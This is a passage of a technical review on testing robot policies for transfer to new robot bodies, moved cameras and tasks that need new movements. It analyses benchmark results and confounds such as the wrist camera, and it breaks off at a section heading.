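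These scores combine the effects of a new body and randomised scenes, because the test scenes vary in background, lighting, clutter and table height. Qwen's results on the training platform help to separate the two. On that platform, Qwen-RobotManip with end-effector commands scored 74.0% in clean scenes and 60.8% in randomised ones, while π0.5 scored 73.1% and 47.9%. The new bodies therefore lowered Qwen-RobotManip's score by about 37 further points and π0.5's by about 40. Qwen-RobotManip kept 39% of its randomised-scene score and π0.5 kept 16%, so Qwen-RobotManip probably transfers better, but part of its threefold lead comes from handling randomised scenes better.

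Qwen attributes the lead to expressing movements in the camera's coordinates. Suppose two arms have grippers mounted at a right angle to each other. The same five-centimetre movement to the right in the image might be (5, 0, 0) in one gripper's coordinates and (0, 5, 0) in the other's, but it has the same camera coordinates for both. The idea is sensible, but it requires a calibrated camera. The comparison with π0.5 does not isolate the effect of camera coordinates, because the two models also differ in architecture and pretraining data. Qwen-RobotManip's pretraining data already included Panda, UR5e and ARX arms. Fine-tuning Qwen-RobotManip twice, once with camera coordinates and once with coordinates fixed to the robot's base, would be a fairer test.

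RoboCasa-X tests few-shot rather than zero-shot transfer. Policies first train on data from three source robots (IIWA, Kinova3 and UR5e), then on a mixture of that data and 50 demonstrations per task from the target robot. The tasks include moving objects between counter and sink and turning on a tap. Sridhar and colleagues argue that 50 demonstrations are too few to cover the variety in kitchens and objects, so a high score must depend on the source robots' data. Their comparison with a policy trained on the target-robot demonstrations alone makes it possible to check this.

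Two of the three target robots use the same Panda arm with different grippers, which helps separate the effect of the gripper from that of the arm. One has a Robotiq gripper that two of the source robots also use, and the other has the Panda's own gripper, which no source robot has. With the Robotiq gripper, training on 3,000 source demonstrations per task often matched or beat training on 900 demonstrations from the target robot, as long as the policy also learned to predict extra descriptions of the behaviour. With the Panda's own gripper, training on the source data fell well short of training on data from the target robot. Since the arm is the same, the gripper must account for most of the difference. Results on a new robot could therefore depend heavily on whether its gripper appeared in the source data.

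The comparison is also uneven because the source robots supplied more than three times as many demonstrations as the same-robot condition. It therefore does not show that the two kinds of data are equally useful, but it suggests that about three demonstrations from other robots can replace one from the target robot when the gripper is familiar.

The extra descriptions include boxes around the relevant objects, short phrases such as "move left and down", and traces of the end-effector's future path in the image. The traces helped most overall. Excluding the tap task, the descriptions raised success by 5% for policies trained only on the target robot, by 15% with 900 source demonstrations per task and by 19% with 3,000. The gains probably grew because a path across the image looks similar for every arm, so learning to predict it pushes the policy to process different arms in the same way. On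 the tap task, the gains shrank as source data was added, from 22% to 4% to 1%. Taps vary little, so the policies needed the source data less, and a benchmark made only of such tasks would be a poor test of transfer.

### One pair or a population

A result on one pair of robots may depend on a peculiarity of that pair. Fan and colleagues avoided this by generating about a million arms with random joints, link shapes, masses, motors and colours. A check for self-collision removed 84.4% of the arms, and a check that each arm could reach a set of sample grasps removed 97.5% of the rest. A planner then tried two tasks with each remaining arm, and the researchers kept the successful runs. The test episodes used arms and scenes held out of training.

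This procedure solves a major problem in body-transfer tests. The planner has already succeeded with each test arm in its test scene, so a failure cannot mean that the arm is incapable of the task. The screening also skews the mix of arms, since only 0.016% of six-joint candidates passed both checks, compared with 0.653% of eight-joint ones. Unless the generator compensates, six-joint arms, which are common in industry, will be rare in both training and testing.

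OmniAct succeeded in 63.0% of 2,000 test episodes, the best baseline in 57.9% and π0.5 in 17.8%. We can learn little about the method from the large gap between OmniAct and π0.5, because that version of π0.5 had trained on data from a Franka arm and OmniAct on hundreds of thousands of generated arms. The best baseline is the useful comparison because it learned from the same simulated runs and camera views as OmniAct, but without a description of the body. That description, which lists each joint's position and axis of motion in the camera's coordinates and how the joints connect, therefore raised the success rate by 5.1 percentage points. Removing the outside camera views as well, which left only the wrist camera, lowered it by another 36.8 points.

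OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra also controlled the arms in three of the six task families. It succeeded in 41.1% of episodes within 500 steps, compared with 64.7% for OmniAct. Its success rate rose to 54.8% with 1,000 steps, so it trailed partly because it was slow.

The gap between the two policies varied widely by task, which the averages don't show. In closing tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 69.2% of episodes and OmniAct in 71.8%. In picking up objects, the figures were 1.9% and 70.4%. A rough push from any part of the gripper is often enough to close something, whereas a grasp needs the fingers in the right place. A body-transfer test made up only of tasks that tolerate imprecise contact would have shown almost no difference between the two policies.

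### How different an "unseen" body is

Fan and colleagues call their test arms unseen, and so they are, but they come from the same generator as the training arms. Ai, Christensen and Su (2026), in *Intelligence Across Embodiments*, object to this use of the word in general. They write that calling a robot "unseen" "says little about the difficulty of generalization", since an unseen robot could be a near copy of a training robot or something entirely new. They ask researchers to report:

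- how the test robot differs from the robots used in training;
- which control interface the policy uses;
- what the study assumes about the task;
- what information about the body the policy receives at test time;
- what interaction data from the test robot is available, so that readers can distinguish zero-shot from few-shot results.

The first item is the hardest to supply, because bodies differ in many ways at once. OmniAct tries to capture these differences in a single number, the distance between two bodies. A typical generated arm is 0.116 from its nearest neighbour in the collection. The real Franka arm, which is not in the training set, is at 0.065, so it is less novel than most of the generated arms. A small commercial arm called OpenYAM is at 0.545, further out than almost 99% of the collection. Distance seems to affect success: in real trials, the baseline without the body description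 succeeded in 11 of 20 attempts on the Franka and none of 20 on the OpenYAM. The simulated score of 63.0% mostly concerns bodies similar to some in the training set, and is much weaker evidence about arms like the OpenYAM.

The relevant differences between bodies are easier to measure in mobile robots. *Cross-Embodiment Motion Planning by Coupling Body-Agnostic World Model with Differentiable Ego-Dynamics* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one navigation policy trained for seven simulated robots and tested on two others. The first, a Jackal, is 0.48 metres long, within the range of the training robots. The policy transferred to it without retraining and did better than a conventional planner. The second, called iw.hub, is 1.42 metres long, while the longest training robot is 0.89 metres. The policy did worse than the planner on iw.hub, mostly because the robot hit things. Since neither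 robot was used in training, their length predicts these results much better than whether they were "unseen".

The same study left individual robots out of the data for its world model, the part of the system that predicts what the camera will show next. Leaving out a humanoid called H1 raised the error of the model's imagined images by only 1.6%, and navigation success did not change significantly. The model's error after taking in new images rose by 10%, probably because of camera height rather than the robot's identity, since H1's camera was about 1.5 metres up and few of the remaining cameras were as high.

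Ai and colleagues also want researchers to distinguish robots that supplied training data for other tasks, as in P2A and R2R-Lift, from robots that supplied none, as in OmniAct-Bench. They add that we don't yet know which "calibration experiences" on a new robot would most improve its performance on other tasks. This is the same question as how to choose proxy tasks, applied to a new robot with limited time for collecting demonstrations.

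### Keeping a motion or finding a new strategy

Ai and colleagues distinguish motion-level from strategy-level transfer. In motion-level transfer, the new robot reproduces the same movement or pattern of contact, and only the joint movements differ. In strategy-level transfer, the new robot has to reach the goal in another way. In their example, one robot can shake a garment open, but another may be too slow or weak for that and should unfold it step by step.

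R2R-Lift and P2A both test motion-level transfer. The UR5e should move its gripper much as the Sawyer did, and Ant should follow the point robot's route. Methods that learn a correspondence are well suited to this because the source demonstrations contain a movement to translate. But they have no obvious way to find a different strategy when the new robot needs one. For example, if the old kitchen arm lifts the cup from above and the new arm cannot get its gripper above the cup, the new arm cannot perform even a perfect translation of the demonstration.

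A shared end-effector interface makes strategy-level transfer even harder. Ai and colleagues point out that such an interface assumes a task is done once the end-effector has moved correctly, which is false for tasks that need the whole body or a particular dynamic response. They expect hand-designed interfaces to bring quick gains now but limit progress later, and would prefer systems that learn shared representations from many bodies. The history of computer vision and chess programs partly supports them, but data from physical robots is far more expensive to collect than images or simulated chess games, so hand-designed interfaces may remain the better choice for longer than they did in those fields.

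Some evidence suggests that a policy can learn to choose a strategy that suits the body. Fan and colleagues observed that OmniAct picked up an object from above with an arm that could easily reach it, but from the side with a shorter arm at the edge of its reach. This is plausible because the planner used to produce the training data worked out a feasible grasp for each arm separately. However, these are only a few examples, and the researchers did not measure how often the policy chose well.

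A designer can build a test for strategy-level transfer. In the kitchen, the designer would choose a cup and a starting place where the new arm cannot use the old arm's grasp, then use a planner to confirm that copying the old arm's gripper path fails and that some other path succeeds. Without both checks, a failure could mean that the task is impossible for the new arm, and a success could mean that the old movement still worked.

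### Whether more training bodies help

The evidence appears to conflict on whether adding source domains or training bodies helps. Adding source domains did not help PLP in the larger maze, whether the target was another point robot or Ant. In *OmniAct*, halving the number of training bodies lowered success by 6.5 points, and cutting the number to one eighth lowered success by 26.8 points.

Extra bodies play different roles in the two experiments. In P2A, the target robot is always Ant, and Ant's own proxy demonstrations are already available, so another source robot adds no information about how Ant moves. It can only show the route again in another form, and it adds another set of codes to align. Going from two domains to five raises the number of pairs to align from one to ten. OmniAct has no data from its test arms, so transfer to them depends entirely on similar arms in the training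 set. Adding training arms makes it more likely that the set includes a similar one.

The policies also receive different information about the body. PLP gets an arbitrary domain label. The labels for two robots don't show that one has slightly longer legs than the other, so the policy cannot use them to work out how to control a robot whose leg length falls between theirs. OmniAct gets the positions and axes of the joints, which vary smoothly from arm to arm. The baseline without this description still reached 57.9%, so the policy can infer a good deal about the body from images and joint readings, which also provide continuous information.

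OmniAct's result does not prove that variety of bodies helps, because some or all of the 26.8-point difference could come from having less data. The full collection has about 1.03 million runs on about 800,000 arms, or roughly 1.3 runs per arm, so removing seven eighths of the arms also removes about seven eighths of the runs, along with many scenes and objects. The researchers could separate the two effects by training on one eighth of the arms with eight times as many runs for each.

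RoboCasa-X does not settle the matter either, since its larger dataset has more demonstrations from the same three source robots. The best evidence comes from a 2025 study of walking robots. Ai and colleagues, some of whom worked on that study, report that adding new bodies to the training set produced broader generalisation than adding more data from a fixed set of bodies. That is the right comparison, but walking involves little contact with objects, so the result may not carry over to grippers. Ai and colleagues say that finding out how far the gains extend will require experiments that vary bodies, tasks and environments together.

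## Testing transfer to a different camera viewpoint

Moving the camera changes only the image, so the experimenter knows that the arm can still do the task. The experimenter can also pair any image with one taken at the same moment by the other camera, whereas with a new body it can be unclear which states of the two robots correspond. However, it may be unclear whether the new image shows enough to do the task. For example, if the camera is behind the arm, the arm may hide the cup just as the gripper closes.

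### What stays the same when the camera moves

In *Selective Cross-View Consistency for World Action Models*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) treat two images of the same physical state, taken from different camera positions or directions, as requiring the same action, provided that both images show what the task needs and the camera change does not alter what the task means. An instruction such as "take the cup on the left" would break the second condition if "left" meant left in the image.

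The premise also depends on which coordinates the policy uses to express actions. Base coordinates are fixed to the robot's mount, so a movement of 10 cm along the counter is (10, 0) whichever camera is in use. Camera coordinates turn with the camera. If a second camera is turned 30 degrees about the vertical relative to the first, the same movement is (10, 0) for the first camera and about (8.7, −5) for the second. A policy that outputs (10, 0) in camera coordinates for both images sends the gripper 30 degrees off course with the second camera, leaving it about 5 cm from where it should be. Huang and colleagues therefore checked that the recorded actions in their dataset matched the gripper's displacements along the base axes, and any camera test should include the same check.

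Camera coordinates are still a reasonable choice for a policy. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *From Fixed to Free Cameras*, point out that a movement to the left in the image is then always a movement to the left in the action, wherever the camera stands. Their method, CamVLA, outputs a movement Δp_c in camera coordinates, estimates the camera's rotation R relative to the base from the same image, and sends the arm the movement Δp_b = R Δp_c. The camera's position τ has no effect because a movement is the difference between two positions:

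(R p₁ + τ) − (R p₀ + τ) = R(p₁ − p₀).

With CamVLA, the output that should stay the same across cameras is Δp_b, not Δp_c.

The same distinction matters in training. Huang and colleagues work with a world action model, a policy that predicts future camera images along with the robot's actions. Their method, selective cross-view consistency (SCVC), feeds the model two images of one state and penalises differences between its two outputs. Let D₀ and D_p be the outputs for the standard and the moved camera, and u₀ and u_p the correct ones. The loss is

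½‖D₀ − u₀‖² + ½‖D_p − u_p‖² + λ‖D₀ − D_p‖².

Setting its derivatives to zero gives

D₀ − D_p = (u₀ − u_p)/(1 + 4λ).

For actions in base coordinates, u₀ = u_p, so the penalty pushes both outputs towards the same correct answer. For predicted images, u₀ and u_p differ, and with λ = 2 the penalty shrinks the difference to one ninth of what it should be. If a pixel should have brightness 0.9 from one camera and 0 from the other, the model predicts 0.5 and 0.4. SCVC therefore applies the penalty only to outputs that the camera should not affect, such as actions and the arm's own future readings. When Huang and colleagues also applied it to predicted images, the images from unusual angles blurred towards an average of the two views.

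By the same formula, applying the penalty to actions in camera coordinates would be harmful. In the 30-degree turn example, both movements would be about 13 degrees off course.

### A viewpoint test without images

Kim and colleagues tested a change of viewpoint in V-R2R without using a camera. Both domains contain the same two-link arm, and the state lists the positions of its joints. The source domain projects these positions onto a viewing plane offset by 30 degrees, so the point (1, 1) becomes (1, 0.7). A plain 30-degree tilt would give 0.87, so anyone rebuilding the test should check the projection in the code. Nothing can be hidden from view and the states in the two domains correspond exactly, so V-R2R is closer to the relabelled mazes than to a test with a real camera.

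For a two-link arm with a shifted viewpoint, GAMA's state map had an average error of 0.09, compared with 5.12 for the best competing method. Kim and colleagues also ran GAMA on 64 × 64 images, where it needed about as many proxy tasks and source demonstrations as it did with joint positions. A related test, V-R2W, rotates the view by 180 degrees and also changes the movement the task requires.

GAMA's success with images may have depended on the simplicity of a flat, two-link arm. It mostly failed when Watahiki and colleagues tested it on a task where the robot also had to find the right object in the image.

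### V2V-Reach

In the V2V-Reach test, a simulated arm faces three balls of different colours in a random order. Each task is to reach the ball of one colour. Watahiki and colleagues use two colours for the proxy tasks, with demonstrations from both camera positions, and the third for the target task, with demonstrations from the source camera only. There are 300 demonstrations per colour. The policy receives a camera image along with the gripper's position and opening, and it outputs changes to that position and opening.

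The gripper readings and actions mean the same thing in both domains, so the method only has to align the images. The order of the balls changes between trials, so the policy can't succeed reliably by memorising a location. It has to recognise the third colour from a camera position where no demonstration shows the robot moving to that ball. The third ball does appear in the proxy images from that camera, so it isn't a new object.

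The table gives the mean success rate and standard deviation over nine training runs.

| Method | Success on the target colour |
|---|---|
| PLP | 0.64 ± 0.13 |
| PLP with TCC | 0.58 ± 0.14 |
| PLP with a discriminator instead of MMD | 0.46 ± 0.34 |
| PLP with a discriminator and TCC | 0.67 ± 0.18 |
| PLP with the BC loss and TCC only | 0.52 ± 0.29 |
| PLP with the BC loss only | 0.50 ± 0.11 |
| Contextual policy | 0.14 ± 0.12 |
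| GAMA | 0.12 ± 0.18 |
| Flat BC | 0.08 ± 0.06 |
| CDIL | 0.03 ± 0.05 |

A policy would succeed one time in three if it picked a ball at random and always reached it, or if it ignored the image and always went to the middle ball. Every version of PLP succeeds more often than this, and the other four methods succeed far less often.

A policy can score below one in three because it fails to reach any ball, which is a failure of control, or because it reaches balls reliably but chooses the wrong ones, which requires it to use the image. In the example runs that Watahiki and colleagues show, flat BC heads for the ball of a proxy task, so it seems to choose the wrong ball rather than miss. They attribute the poor results of GAMA and CDIL to instability when training on images, which would be more likely to make the arm miss every ball. The success rate alone cannot distinguish these failures,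 so an experimenter should also record which ball the arm reached, if any.

Some of the successes in the better scores may also be lucky guesses, since a guess picks the right ball one time in three. If a policy never misses, and in each trial either recognises the right ball or guesses, a score of 0.64 means that it recognises the ball in 46% of trials, and 0.50 means 25%. A policy that sometimes misses must recognise the ball more often than this to get the same score. The success rate from the source camera would show how much PLP lost by changing cameras.

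Small differences between the versions of PLP mean little, because PLP with TCC scored 0.68 instead of 0.58 in a separate comparison without any change in method. In that same comparison, giving the action decoder the full state lowered success to 0.38, but success was 0.64 when the only extra input was the gripper readings. The harm therefore seems to come from the image and not from inputs like the gripper readings, which mean the same in both domains.

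V2V-Reach uses a single pair of cameras, so a good score is evidence of transfer between those two positions but not to a third. The score also doesn't measure how far the camera could move before the policy failed.

### Graded camera changes in LIBERO-Plus

LIBERO-Plus is a benchmark that modifies LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Its camera track has 1,599 task instances in which the scene camera, which films the workspace from outside, has moved. The camera can change in four ways:

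- azimuth, by circling the scene up to 75 degrees to either side;
- elevation, by rising 15 degrees;
- distance, on a scale from 100 to 200;
- orientation, by turning on the spot up to 10 degrees.

Unlike the two-by-two grid, this design uses tasks the policy already has demonstrations of, recorded from the standard camera. It tests whether the policy can still do them after the camera moves. In the plain version, the policy has no data from the moved cameras.

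Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a world action model, Cosmos Policy, to use only the scene camera in its standard position. The model succeeded in 93.2% of standard trials and 26.0% of trials on the camera track. Its success rate was 61.3% when the camera turned on the spot, 21.4% when it changed azimuth or elevation, and 7.5% when it changed distance. For changes in azimuth or elevation, the success rate fell from 53% at the mildest of five severity levels to 3% at the most severe.

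The model's actions failed at the severe levels of that group, but its predicted images stayed about as realistic as at the mild levels. A low score there is therefore weak evidence that the model cannot process the new view. It may process the view well enough to predict a plausible image and still fail to connect it to the right action. However, the realism measure compares whole collections of images, so it would not detect a realistic image of the wrong movement.

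### The wrist-camera confound

Many policies also use a camera mounted on the robot's wrist. This camera moves with the arm, so its image barely changes when someone moves the scene camera. A policy can therefore score well on the camera track by relying on the wrist view.

Huang and colleagues measured this by blacking out one camera at a time on the released Cosmos Policy, which uses two. They ran 1,200 trials per condition on camera-perturbed tasks.

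| Condition | Success | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Both cameras on | 80.5% | 78.2 to 82.6 |
| Scene camera replaced by noise | 69.7% | 67.0 to 72.2 |
| Scene camera blacked out | 66.6% | 63.9 to 69.2 |
| Wrist camera blacked out | 0.2% | 0.1 to 0.7 |

The policy solved two thirds of the tasks without using the camera that the benchmark moves, so these successes cannot be due to recognising the scene from a new angle.

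The 0.2% is weaker evidence than the 66.6%, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. A policy that succeeds without an input did not need it, but a policy that fails may have needed the input or may have been disrupted by the black image because nothing like it appeared in training.

The wrist camera also changes how robust a policy appears. The released policy fell 19.0 points, from 98.5% on standard tasks to 79.5% on the full camera track. The scene-only version scored about five points lower when the camera stayed in place, but it fell 67.2 points on the track, from 93.2% to 26.0%. Another policy, OpenVLA-OFT, scored 56.4% on the track with a wrist camera and 10.4% without one.

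Someone deploying a robot may be happy to rely on the wrist camera, and for them 79.5% is the relevant score for whether the robot will keep working after someone bumps the tripod. To test whether the policy learned to act correctly from a new viewpoint, the experimenter has to remove the wrist view in both training and testing. Removing it only in testing would repeat the problem with the black image.

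### The carve-and-hold-out protocol

Training on images from moved cameras makes policies more robust, but it complicates the test. If the training cameras cover the same positions as the benchmark, no test position is new. If they all stay close to the standard position, the policy may fail at severe angles simply because it has no data from anywhere near them. An early training set of Huang and colleagues had no azimuth beyond 31 degrees, and every version of their method failed at the severe angles. Their carve-and-hold-out protocol covers most of the range and leaves deliberate gaps:

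1. Take a recorded state from a demonstration, reset the simulator to it, and render it from the standard camera and from a moved one. Both images get the recorded action as their label. The final set has 583,648 such pairs.
2. Remove bands of camera positions from training. For azimuth, the training set covers 0 to 62 degrees on either side, except for the band from 20 to 30. For distance, it covers 100 to 175, except for 128 to 142.
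3. Where the benchmark uses only a few values, train on different ones. The training cameras turn on the spot by 3, 5 or 7 degrees, while the main test cameras turn by 4, 6, 8 or 10. The only raised elevation in training is 8 degrees, and the test uses 15.
4. Run an automatic check that no held-out value appears in the training data.
5. Sort the official test tasks by camera position. Tasks inside the trained bands are in distribution relative to the camera positions in training, those in the gaps test interpolation, and those past the ends test extrapolation.
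6. Train two models from the same starting point, on the same pairs and for equally long. One uses SCVC with λ = 2. The other, a matched control, has λ = 0 and is otherwise identical.
7. Decide on the main comparisons before testing. Huang and colleagues chose interpolation and extrapolation in azimuth.

The control matters because it was also trained on images from moved cameras. Comparing SCVC only with a policy trained at the standard camera position would not separate the effect of the penalty from that of the extra images.

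Each task had ten trials. The table gives success rates for the first pair of training runs and the differences, in percentage points, for both pairs. Brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

| Camera change | Tasks | Control | SCVC | Difference, first seed | Difference, second seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azimuth, trained range | 294 | 84.0% | 88.5% | +4.5 (2.7 to 6.4) | +3.4 (1.8 to 4.9) |
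| Azimuth, interpolation | 49 | 86.3% | 85.1% | −1.2 (−4.3 to 1.8) | −4.3 (−7.6 to −1.2) |
| Azimuth, extrapolation | 100 | 63.8% | 76.0% | +12.2 (7.4 to 17.0) | +15.5 (11.7 to 19.4) |
| Distance, extrapolation | 99 | 67.0% | 71.2% | +4.2 (0.7 to 7.9) | +4.4 (0.6 to 8.5) |
| Elevation, extrapolation | 386 | 54.9% | 63.7% | +8.8 (6.4 to 11.1) | +4.8 (3.1 to 6.6) |

SCVC clearly helps beyond the trained range of azimuth, and retraining both models with a second random seed gave the same result. It does not help inside the gap. When the camera was turned in place, SCVC made no clear difference in either region, but the control already succeeded in about 90% of those trials.

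The azimuth gap is an easy test of interpolation because it is only 10 degrees wide, so no test camera in it is more than 5 degrees from a trained one. The control did slightly better there than in the trained range, which includes more severe angles. A wider gap would be more informative. The extrapolation cameras are up to 13 degrees past the end of the trained range and are also the most extreme in the benchmark. Part of the control's lower score on them could come from views that are hard even for a model trained on them. A third model trained on the full range, including the held-out views, would separate the difficulty of the views from the effect of not training on them.

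The second seed's loss in the gap is harder to dismiss than the first's because its interval excludes zero. Most of it comes from the control, which succeeded in 18 more of 490 trials than with the first seed, while SCVC's total changed by three. Fourteen of those 18 extra successes were on one long task whose success rate varies a lot between training runs. But SCVC may also cause a small real loss. On LIBERO's "goal" tasks, the control succeeded in every interpolation trial with both seeds, while SCVC succeeded in 95.6% and 90.0%.

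The gain, 12.2 points on average, also varied widely by type of task. SCVC raised success at the extrapolation angles by 40.8 points on LIBERO's "spatial" tasks but lowered it by 11.6 points on the "object" tasks. Huang and colleagues suggest that agreement between views helps the arm go to the right place but does not help with the fine geometry of a grasp. This explanation fits the results, but they did not test it separately.

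### Held-out cameras with another policy and on a real arm

*Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, used a similar penalty with π0.5, which outputs only actions. The group again masked the wrist camera throughout and also left gaps between the training camera positions. The penalty again helped beyond the trained range in azimuth and distance. Both studies trained at an elevation of 8 degrees and tested at 15. At 15 degrees, the π0.5 policy did worse than its matched control with both seeds, whereas SCVC did better than its control. The penalty's effect at a new elevation therefore depends on the model or the training details, and the azimuth result is more reliable.

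They also ran a control with deliberately wrong pairs, in which the penalty compared outputs for images of different states while every image kept its correct action label. With training cameras that covered the whole benchmark, success on the camera track was 87.2% with correct pairs, 79.8% without the penalty and 25.8% with wrong pairs. Wrong pairs were much worse than no penalty because they pushed the policy towards one average action for all states.

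In simulation, a reset produces perfect pairs. On a real robot, Huang and colleagues instead filmed each demonstration with three synchronised cameras. They then tested three tasks (putting a battery in a box, closing a laptop and taking headphones off a stand) from three new camera positions, with 10 trials per task and position. From the new positions, the policy with the penalty succeeded in 67 of 90 trials and the control in 48. From the training positions, they succeeded in 79 and 80 trials respectively, so the penalty helped only from new camera positions.

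The largest gain, from 11 to 20 successes in 30, came at the highest, most top-down position. Success also rose from 17 to 23 in 30 at a position between two training cameras in azimuth. This differs from the simulated result for interpolation, but the sample is small and three cameras probably leave much wider gaps. The headphones remained difficult, with 14 successes in 30, partly because the new views hid the thin band near the moment of contact. Some of those failures could come from missing information rather than poor transfer. Training a policy on demonstrations from the new position would show how well any policy can do from there.

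### Methods that estimate or receive the camera's position

CamVLA's tests show why reports should give scores from trained cameras alongside scores from new ones. In simulation, Li and colleagues moved the camera around the robot from −90 to 90 degrees, training at every 15 degrees and testing at the 5-degree steps in between. Every test camera was therefore 5 degrees from the nearest trained one, so the test measured only interpolation. They excluded the wrist camera. π0 succeeded in 33.2% of trials at the new angles, and in 51.4% with CamVLA added.

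Most of that gain was already present at the trained angles. Li and colleagues report that success at the better of the two neighbouring trained angles averaged 36.5% for π0 and 54.4% for CamVLA, so both policies lost about 3 points at the new angles. CamVLA learned more from demonstrations with many different cameras, and it kept that advantage at the new angles between them.

When the training cameras were spaced further apart, at every 45 degrees, success at new angles between them fell sharply, to 16.8% for π0 and 21.2% for CamVLA. CamVLA reached only 26.3% even when given the true camera rotation, so errors in the estimated rotation explain only part of the fall. Li and colleagues attribute most of it to the unfamiliar images.

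The researchers trained on a real arm with five cameras, then rotated three test cameras around the robot's base. Each number below is an average over five tasks, with 300 trials in total.

| Rotation from the usual position | π0 | π0 with CamVLA |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 63.3% | 79.0% |
| 5° | 53.3% | 68.0% |
| 10° | 39.3% | 55.3% |
| 15° | 16.0% | 29.3% |

CamVLA's lead stays between 13 and 16 points throughout. By 15 degrees, CamVLA has lost 50 points and π0 has lost 47, which leaves CamVLA with 37% of its starting score and π0 with 25%. CamVLA's score at 15 degrees is nearly double π0's, but much of the difference is already there before the camera moves, so that comparison alone overstates CamVLA's advantage in robustness. At 15 degrees, CamVLA's estimate of the camera's position was off by 27 cm, which did no harm because the position cancels out. Its estimate of the camera's rotation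 was off by 9.4 degrees, which does change the robot's movement.

In *G³VLA*, Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead give the policy the camera's calibration, meaning its measured position, direction and lens properties. They rendered LIBERO's "goal" demonstrations from 16 camera positions and tested on 8 others, including some much further round the scene or much lower. Success at the new positions rose from 80.6% for π0 to 87.0% for G³VLA, and at the trained positions from 86.1% to 89.1%. The larger gain at the new positions is better evidence of improved transfer than an equal gain at both would be. But the averages come from three saved versions of each model, so they give little idea of how much another training run would change the result.

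Peng and colleagues kept the wrist camera on, and they note that the policy must rely on it when the target is partly outside the scene image. This may help explain why plain π0 still succeeded in 68.3% of trials at the hardest new position. The comparison between the two policies is still fair because both have the wrist camera. Running both with the scene camera blacked out would show how much the wrist view contributes.

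The tests of G³VLA on a real arm are too small to support strong conclusions. Each score for new cameras comes from 12 trials, so a single trial changes the score by 8.3 percentage points. In a test-tube task, G³VLA made no difference to π0 at the new camera positions. With π0.5, it raised the number of successful trials at the end of training from 5 to 7 out of 12.

### Current LIBERO-Plus camera scores

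The 2026 scores on the LIBERO-Plus camera track depend heavily on which cameras a policy uses and where they stood in training.

| Policy | Wrist camera | Scene cameras in fine-tuning | Camera-track success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos Policy, as released | yes | standard position | 79.5% |
| Cosmos Policy, scene-only | no | standard position | 26.0% |
| π0.5 | masked | standard position | 16.8% |
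| π0.5 | masked | moved cameras, unpaired | 74.7% |
| π0.5, matched control | masked | same-state pairs | 79.8% ± 0.8 |
| π0.5 with the cross-view penalty | masked | same-state pairs | 87.2% ± 0.4 |

Scene-only policies can therefore do well on the track once their training includes moved cameras. The 87.2% score is an average over three training runs, and the test cameras came from the same range of positions as the training cameras. It is strong evidence that a policy can learn to act correctly from many known viewpoints, but not that it could do so from an unfamiliar one. The similar scores of 79.5% and 79.8% have different causes. The released policy can rely on its wrist camera, while the π0.5 control has trained on the moved views.

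None of these scores measures what V2V-Reach measures, because the policies have demonstrations of every task they are tested on, and the paired training sets also show those tasks from moved cameras. The simulator also supplies the matching between images, which methods must find for themselves in V2V-Reach. A designer could combine the two tests by rendering most LIBERO tasks from both the standard and the moved cameras, and a few from the standard camera only. Testing the policy on those few tasks from a moved camera would show whether what it learned about the viewpoint carries over to a task it has never seen from there.

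## Testing tasks that require actions absent from the proxy data

Even if the body and camera stay the same, a target task can need movements that no proxy demonstration contains. In the kitchen, the proxy demonstrations move a cup between marked spots on the counter. A target task can differ from them in four ways:

- The cup has to go to an unmarked spot between two marks. The goal is new, but the arm can reach it with familiar movements.
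- Some demonstrations carry the cup from the sink to the stove and others from the stove to the fridge, and the arm now has to do both in one run. The movements are familiar, but their order is new.
- Every demonstration slides the cup away from the robot, and the arm now has to pull it back. The direction of movement is new.
- The cup has to go onto a high shelf, or a bowl replaces the cup. The states or objects are new.

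One task can combine several of these requirements. For instance, lifting a cup to a high shelf moves the arm to heights absent from the proxy data and may also require longer upward movements than any in that data.

### Checking which demand a task makes

An experimenter can find out what a target task demands by comparing successful runs of it with the proxy data. The source demonstrations supply such runs for the source domain. For the target domain, the experimenter has to record a few reference runs and keep them out of training and out of every decision about the method. The comparison has four steps, which the experimenter repeats for each domain:

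1. Put all readings on comparable scales and leave out one proxy demonstration at a time. For each of its states, measure the distance to the nearest state in the other proxy demonstrations. The 95th percentile of these distances is a reasonable limit for a "familiar" state.
2. Find the nearest proxy state to each state in the reference runs. If many of the distances exceed the limit, the task needs new states. Objects need a separate check, because the recorded state may omit them.
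3. Where the state is familiar, compare the action with the actions recorded at nearby proxy states. If none is similar, search the rest of the proxy data. A match elsewhere means that the robot has to make a known movement in a new place. No match means that the movement itself is new.
4. If every state and action has a match nearby, look for a single proxy demonstration that follows the same route. If there is one, and it differs only in where it stops, only the goal is new. If the matches come from several demonstrations, the order is new.

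For example, suppose four rooms, A, B, C and D, form a ring, and the proxy data contain only shortest routes from A. The target task is to go from A to B the long way round, through D and C. The proxy data include the steps from A to D and from D to C, which together make a shortest route to C. They do not include the step from C to B, because the demonstrations only cross between those rooms from B to C. If the proxy data also contain shortest routes from C, they include all three steps, and only the order is new. Whether the detour requires a new movement can therefore depend on where the proxy demonstrations start.

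A task can also require new actions from one robot but not the other. One arm may follow a path with familiar joint movements, while another has to turn its wrist in a direction its proxy demonstrations never used. The same path might look familiar for both arms in gripper coordinates, so the experimenter should compare the commands the policy actually outputs.

*A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) presents a broader classification called STAR-Gen. It sorts changes to a base task, such as putting a carrot on a plate, by what they affect. A change is visual if the robot's first images differ, semantic if the instruction differs, and behavioural if an expert would act differently. One change can belong to several categories. Moving the carrot is visual and behavioural, an instruction to rotate a bottle instead of picking it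 up is semantic and behavioural, and replacing the carrot with a zucchini is all three.

All four kitchen tasks involve a behavioural change, while moving the camera is a purely visual change. Gao and colleagues concentrate on short tasks and leave out the reordering of subtasks, so they have no separate entry for familiar movements in a new order. Whether a change counts as behavioural depends on what an expert does in the base task, not on the training data, so moving the carrot ten centimetres is a behavioural change even for a robot that has trained on carrots all over the table. A behavioural change therefore means that the robot must act differently than in the base task, but we need to compare the task with the proxy data to know whether the robot must do something new.

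### Opening a window after learning to close one

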